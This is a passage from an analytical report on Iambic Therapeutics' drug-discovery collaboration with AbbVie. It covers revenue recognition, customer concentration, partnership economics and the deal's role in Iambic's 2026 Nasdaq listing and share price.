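Revenue depends on Iambic's estimate of the total cost, which is hard to predict for early research. Suppose that in year 3 of the invented contract, Iambic realised the work would cost $75 million instead of $60 million. By the end of that year it would have spent $45 million, which is 60% of the new total instead of 75% of the old one. Its revenue to date would be 60% of $35 million, or $21 million, leaving $3.5 million for year 3 instead of $8.75 million. If the new estimate were $90 million, it would have done only half the work and year 3 revenue would be zero, although AbbVie would have paid the same amount in every case.

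A lower estimate brings revenue forward. This gives managers some influence over the timing, although auditors check the estimates and total revenue can't exceed the $35 million that AbbVie pays.

A cancellation can increase reported revenue. If AbbVie ended the invented contract at the end of year 2 and Iambic owed it no more work and no refund, Iambic would immediately recognize the remaining $17.5 million of deferred revenue. Its year 2 revenue would be $29 million instead of $11.5 million, even though it had lost a customer and the chance of any further milestone payments.

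Something similar happened to Voyager Therapeutics when AbbVie ended their two gene therapy agreements in 2020. Voyager's revenue rose from $104 million in 2019 to about $171 million in 2020, largely because it could now count as revenue the money that AbbVie had paid earlier. It reported a profit in 2020, but its revenue fell to $37 million in 2021.

Revenue can also disappear because an upfront payment has run out. AbbVie agreed in January 2023 to pay Immunome, a US cancer drug company, $30 million upfront to look for antibodies. Immunome reported about $14 million of collaboration revenue in 2023 and $9 million in 2024. Immunome (2026) reported $2.9 million for the first quarter of 2025 and none for the first quarter of 2026. These figures are consistent with Immunome gradually using up the $30 million and receiving little to replace it. Its accumulated losses grew by about $54 million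 in the first quarter of 2026, so even revenue at the earlier level would have made little difference.

Iambic's income from AbbVie could follow the same path. The company might report several years of revenue from the upfront payment, then very little until a drug reached a milestone, if one ever did. Neither steady revenue before, say, 2030 nor a fall that year would necessarily show how well the science was going.

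### Few customers and uneven income

Iambic depends on very few customers. Four partners are likely to pay it cash, so at least one must provide 25% or more of the total, and the largest share is probably higher than that because the deals differ so much in size. US companies have to disclose how much of their revenue comes from each customer that provides 10% or more. Iambic's disclosures will be more informative than the number of partners on its website.

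The customers also compete with one another. Besides the overlap between Takeda and AbbVie, Iambic is looking for a migraine drug for Lundbeck, and AbbVie already sells two migraine pills. A successful Lundbeck drug could reduce sales at AbbVie, another of Iambic's most important customers. Contracts can keep the projects separate and confidential, but the risk of conflict limits how many large drugmakers Iambic can serve in the same disease.

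Milestones and royalties make income even less regular. AbCellera, for example, found an antibody that Eli Lilly sold as a Covid-19 treatment, and AbCellera's revenue reached $485 million in 2022, mostly from royalties. New variants then escaped Lilly's antibodies, US regulators withdrew permission to use them, and AbCellera's revenue fell to $38 million in 2023. A royalty on a psoriasis pill would be much steadier than one on a pandemic treatment, but a company with only one or two royalties could still lose most of its income through events outside its control.

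A software business would be steadier, because customers that subscribe to a model usually pay every year whether or not they find a drug. A supplier can also add customers without hiring many more chemists. Takeda's access payments suggest that Iambic can charge for software this way, but it would gain less from a successful drug if it sold only software. Schrödinger sells subscriptions and also has drug projects, but it still loses money.

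### Scientists' time

Partners' projects and Iambic's own drugs need the same chemists, biologists and laboratory machines. Even with an automated laboratory, experienced drug researchers have to decide which compounds to make and interpret the results. When Takeda and AbbVie both want a project to move faster, Iambic's own early research may be delayed because Iambic isn't contractually obliged to do that work for a partner.

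Partners that reimburse research costs often pay a fixed annual rate per scientist. At a hypothetical rate of $400,000, which includes a share of laboratory costs and overheads, 40 scientists would bring in $16 million a year. This would cover their expenses but not compensate Iambic for the drugs they might otherwise have found for it.

A rough calculation shows how large that compensation should be. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of producing a development candidate. If Iambic owned the candidate, it could license it for $30 million, with the same later milestones and royalties that a discovery partner would pay. If it had found the candidate for a partner, it would receive a $5 million milestone instead. On average, Iambic would give up $15 million and receive $2.5 million, so it would need an upfront payment of at least $12.5 million per target to do as well from the partnership,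 assuming it pays for the research in both cases. If the partner paid for it, a smaller upfront payment would be enough.

For three targets, the minimum would be $37.5 million, within the range of AbbVie's recent upfront payments. That minimum depends heavily on whether Iambic could license a new candidate for $30 million. When buyers are scarce, Iambic's three cancer drugs are worth less to it and partnerships are more attractive.

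### Iambic's case for partnerships

With partners' money, Iambic doesn't have to sell as many shares. To raise $30 million at the listing price of $16, it would have had to sell about 1.9 million shares, or about 4% of the company at the $758 million valuation that Nexithon Technologies gives.

In the invented contract, Iambic spends $60 million on research and receives $35 million, so it loses $25 million before any later milestones or royalties. It would gain financially only if those payments were worth more than $25 million after allowing for the chance of failure and the long wait.

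Partnerships also let Iambic work on more targets than it could afford alone. Most drug projects fail, and a company with three drugs in the same field could easily lose all of them. Work for AbbVie in immunology and neuroscience spreads the risk beyond cancer, though every project still relies on the same models.

Miller also treats partnerships as evidence that the technology works. He said in the announcement that the Takeda deal "further validates our industry-leading technology" and showed how many projects Iambic could handle. A drugmaker's willingness to pay is better evidence than praise, but large drugmakers sign many such deals, so these agreements show only that Takeda and AbbVie thought Iambic was worth trying.

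Nexithon Technologies goes further and argues that milestone payments will be the only outside proof that AI-designed molecules are worth paying for at scale. They would be stronger evidence than an upfront payment, because AbbVie would be paying for a result. But a partner that extended its contract or paid to add targets after two years of working with Iambic would also be making a well-informed judgement. A milestone paid only for finding active compounds would be little evidence that Iambic can design a better drug than AbbVie's own chemists.

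Combining partnerships with in-house drugs makes sense for Iambic while it has too little money to develop many drugs alone. It makes most sense when partners pay for the research, as Takeda does, because Iambic then risks little of its own cash on other companies' projects. If AbbVie's upfront payment has to cover all of Iambic's work, the collaboration could compete with IAM1363 for money as well as scientists.

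## The collaboration's part in Iambic's stock market listing

Pharmaphorum noted that Iambic signed up AbbVie as a partner, launched Enchant v3 and publicly filed its prospectus "in the space of a day". Iambic first sold shares to the public a little over three weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 September | AbbVie deal, Enchant v3 launch and public filing |
| 5 October | Iambic files the IND for IAM217, its second cancer drug |
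| 8 October | Iambic sets a price range of $15 to $17 a share |
| 14 October | Iambic sells 9.375 million shares at $16, raising $150 million |
| 15 October | Trading begins on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol IAM |
| 16 October | The shares trade at about $24.50 |

Iambic almost certainly chose the September timing deliberately, but it had ordinary reasons to do so. US companies usually submit a draft prospectus to the regulator confidentially, and must publish it at least 15 days before they start promoting the shares to investors. If Iambic had already signed with AbbVie and the contract was important to its business, the prospectus had to mention it, so it made sense to announce the deal no later than the filing. The timing of Enchant v3's launch is harder to explain by disclosure rules. Iambic could have launched it in August or November, but launching it that day gave investors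 a new product and a famous customer for it at the same time.

### From the price range to the first trades

24/7 Wall St.'s *Iambic Therapeutics sets $15 to $17 range* (2026) reported the amended filing of 8 October. At those prices, the shares on offer were worth between $141 million and $159 million. Four banks, J.P. Morgan, Jefferies, BofA Securities and Citigroup, then collected orders, and Iambic chose $16, the middle of the range, a result that Waldron (2026) called "dead on target" in *Iambic goes public with $150M IPO to accelerate clinical development*. Companies often raise the price when demand is strong and cut it when demand is weak, so demand was probably close to what the banks expected.

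Two existing shareholders, ARK Investment Management and Duquesne Family Office, had indicated that they might buy about $60 million of the shares, or 40% of the offering. Such indications are not binding, but they make an offering much less likely to fail. The banks had an option to buy another 1.4 million shares, worth $22.5 million at the offer price. Banks normally use such an option when the shares rise after listing.

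Nexithon Technologies values Iambic at $758 million at the offer price of $16 a share, while pharmaphorum had given a value of more than $800 million a week earlier. The two figures are consistent, since the first implies about 47.4 million shares, which would have been worth $805 million at the top of the price range.

On 16 October, the second day of trading, the shares were 53% above the offer price and Iambic was worth about $1.16 billion. But Bell pointed out that Iambic had raised much less from its listing than many other biotechnology companies had from theirs in 2026.

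### How Iambic and the press used the deal

AbbVie was most prominent in the coverage at the time of the filing. pharmaphorum named Iambic's new partner in its headline, as did Insider Monkey's *Nvidia Backed This AI Drug Startup*, which also promised a stock market test for AI drug discovery "with unusually recognizable backers". Among the reporters who emphasized other names, Holloway (2026) led *Nvidia-Backed Iambic Therapeutics Files for Nasdaq IPO as 'IAM'* with Nvidia and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and described the listing as a way to pay for cancer trials.

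By October, the deal was less prominent in press coverage. pharmaphorum and Nexithon Technologies listed AbbVie among six partners, and Waldron's headline was about the cancer drugs. If investors had seen the contract as the main reason to buy, reporters would probably have given it more space in the week of the sale.

In its filings, Iambic made the broader claim, quoted by Wu, that its technology has the potential to "disrupt legacy drug discovery paradigms". A company can cite a contract with a large drugmaker to support such a claim. Companies usually mention partners again in the risk section of a prospectus, warning that a partner may end the contract, choose another supplier or never owe a milestone payment. Investors who read only the business summary therefore get a more favorable view of a partnership than they would from the risk section.

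### Why a partner's name matters to investors

Few people who buy shares can judge how well Enchant predicts drug clearance, but AbbVie has chemists who can, and unpublished data to test it on. An investor may reasonably treat AbbVie's decision to pay as a sign that experts examined the technology and liked it. The contract also brings in cash without Iambic having to sell more shares.

Research on earlier listings suggests that investors value prominent partners. Toby Stuart, Ha Hoang and Ralph Hybels found in *Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (1999) that private biotechnology companies with prominent partners and shareholders went public sooner, and at higher valuations, than those without. They attributed much of the benefit to the partner's status.

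How much an investor should learn from a deal depends on how often drugmakers sign with companies whose technology is nothing special. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that Iambic's platform is much better than ordinary drug design. Suppose also that a large drugmaker would sign with 60% of such superior platforms and 30% of ordinary ones. After the deal, the chance that the platform is superior is

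(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 46%

If drugmakers would also sign with half of the ordinary platforms, the figure is only 34%, barely higher than before. These numbers are invented, but AbbVie signs enough discovery deals that the lower one seems closer to the truth. AbbVie can also afford a bad choice, because an upfront payment of $30 million to $65 million, the range in its other recent discovery deals, would be 1% to 3% of its quarterly research spending.

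Takeda had already signed with Iambic in February, so the AbbVie deal gave investors only partly new evidence about Iambic's technology. That evidence would be much stronger if AbbVie had tested the technology independently than if Takeda's choice had reassured AbbVie.

A company about to list has an extra reason to sign a contract, and may accept worse terms to do so. Sean Nicholson, Patricia Danzon and Jeffrey McCullough, in *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality* (2005), found that inexperienced biotechnology companies accepted much lower payments in their first deals with drugmakers. Investors then valued those companies more highly, which made the discount worth accepting. Iambic was well past its first deal, so it may have had less need to offer a discount. But without knowing the size of the upfront payment, investors can't tell whether AbbVie paid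 full price for the technology or paid less in return for the credibility its name gave Iambic.

### What the new money is for

pharmaphorum and Nexithon Technologies took the same planned spending from Iambic's filing. The last row of the table is what remains of the $150 million. It has to cover the banks' fees, which are typically about 7% in a listing of this size, or $10.5 million, and other costs of the sale.

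| Use | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| IAM1363, mid-stage trials | $75m | 50% |
| IAM217, early trials | $15m | 10% |
| IAM-C1, early trials | $15m | 10% |
| AI platform | $20m | 13% |
| Everything else | $25m | 17% |

Iambic plans to spend $105 million on its own cancer drugs, more than five times as much as on the platform. One drug, IAM1363, gets half the budget, which seems inconsistent with Nexithon Technologies' description of the offering as "less a wager on one molecule than on the engine that keeps producing them". If IAM1363 failed in the next two years, investors would have lost most of what they paid for, regardless of what AbbVie's chemists thought of Enchant.

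The budget is only a rough guide to what investors valued, though. Clinical trials cost far more than software, so even a company valued for its technology would spend most of its cash on trials. Money from AbbVie and Takeda may also cover much of the partnership work, so Iambic would not need to raise money for it. The $20 million for the platform should help both sides of the business.

The AbbVie deal could also have persuaded investors who cared mainly about IAM1363 to buy the shares. If the deal made Iambic's technology look sound, it made Iambic's drugs look a little better too. AbbVie's interest in Enchant v3 is a poor reason to expect IAM1363 to work, because the drug predates Enchant, but investors may not have made that distinction.

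### Recursion and Exscientia

Recursion and Exscientia, whose shares lost most of their value, also had large partners. Recursion had an agreement with Bayer when it listed in April 2021, and that December it signed a much bigger one with Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, worth $150 million upfront. Exscientia listed in October 2021, five months after Bristol Myers Squibb agreed to pay it $50 million upfront. In January 2022, Sanofi agreed to pay Exscientia another $100 million upfront and up to $5.2 billion in later payments.

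When Recursion and Exscientia merged in November 2024, their partnerships had together brought in about $450 million in upfront and milestone payments. That was about 2% of the more than $20 billion they could still earn, which investors had long since stopped counting when they valued the companies.

The shares fell partly because of disappointing drugs. Exscientia gave up on one of its main cancer drugs in 2023, and Recursion dropped its most advanced drug in 2025 after longer-term results failed to confirm early signs of benefit. Both companies also spent far more than their partners paid them, and both listed near the top of the market. Biotechnology shares as a whole lost more than half their value between early 2021 and mid-2022.

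The history of these two companies is good evidence that a contract with a famous drugmaker doesn't protect shareholders for long, though two is a small sample and they might have done even worse without those partners. Recursion's early gains, from $18 a share to above $30 soon after its listing, didn't protect shareholders for long either.

Bell reports that Iambic believes it will "chart a different course". Miller's argument about fast chemistry and early results in patients is stronger against Recursion than against Exscientia, because Recursion's first drugs in trials were mostly existing molecules that it hoped to use for new diseases, while Exscientia designed its own.

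Price is a more convincing difference. Recursion and Exscientia were each worth more than $2 billion at their offer prices, with little proof that their drugs worked. Investors who bought Iambic shares at a $758 million valuation paid much less for a similar amount of evidence, but those who bought two days later missed a good part of that discount because the share price had risen.

### ADARx

Another AbbVie partner, ADARx Pharmaceuticals, was seeking a listing in the same weeks. ADARx develops drugs that silence individual genes. In May 2025, AbbVie agreed to pay it $335 million upfront for work in neuroscience, immunology and oncology, the same three areas as the Iambic deal. Insider Monkey's *Can AbbVie’s Backing Help ADARx Win Over Biotech IPO Investors* reported on 28 September that ADARx hoped to raise up to $371.9 million at a valuation of up to $1.74 billion.

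AbbVie committed to buy up to $100 million of ADARx's shares, about 27% of the largest possible offering. This was a much stronger endorsement than a research contract, because a shareholder loses money if the company does badly, while a customer can stop ordering. pharmaphorum's account of Iambic's offering names ARK and Duquesne as likely buyers but not AbbVie.

ADARx's leading drug was already in late-stage trials, while Iambic's was in Phase 1. That alone could explain why ADARx's valuation was much higher, so the gap doesn't show how much AbbVie's support is worth. Still, investors comparing the two offerings could see that AbbVie had committed much more money to ADARx. Contracts with AbbVie were also too common for one to make Iambic stand out.

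### The effect on the share price

Analysts can estimate a deal's effect on a listed company's share price by measuring how much the price changed between just before and just after the announcement, then subtracting the change in similar shares. They cannot do this for the AbbVie deal because Iambic had no public share price on 21 September.

The nearest substitute is a private valuation. Forge's *Iambic Therapeutics IPO*, a page on a marketplace for private shares, puts Iambic at $671 million in April 2026, after the Takeda deal but before AbbVie's. At the offer price in October, the company was worth $608 million, excluding the $150 million of new money. On these figures, the valuation fell by about 9% over the period in which AbbVie signed.

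That is only weak evidence that the deal had no effect. Valuations of private companies often include shares that employees have the right to buy later, and the $758 million figure may leave these out. The value might also have fallen further without AbbVie. pharmaphorum reports that biotechnology listings had slowed after a strong first half of the year, which would have made investors harder to please. Still, the offer price was no higher than the price private investors had apparently paid in April, which makes it harder to argue that the contract raised it sharply.

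The rise after trading began is even harder to credit to AbbVie. Investors had known about the deal for more than three weeks, and the banks had taken it into account when they set the price range. New US shares also usually rise on their first day, by an average of just under 20% since 1980, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Iambic's shares rose much more, by 53% over two days, but strong demand for AI stocks could explain much of the difference.

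The money AbbVie might pay also looks small next to the rise of $8.50 a share. An upfront payment of $30 million to $65 million would be worth $0.63 to $1.37 for each of Iambic's 47.4 million shares. With the invented milestones from the worked example, three projects would be worth about $20 million today, or another $0.41 a share. The total is at most about $1.80 a share, before research costs and excluding royalties. So if the deal had a large effect on the price, it did so mainly by changing what investors thought of Iambic's technology.

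Early prices also reflect the views of a small number of traders. Iambic sold about a fifth of its shares, and existing shareholders usually agree not to sell theirs for 180 days, which would be until about 12 April 2027. If ARK and Duquesne bought as much as they had indicated and kept it, only about 5.6 million shares, or 12% of the company, were available to trade. With so few shares available, a small number of eager buyers can raise the price substantially.
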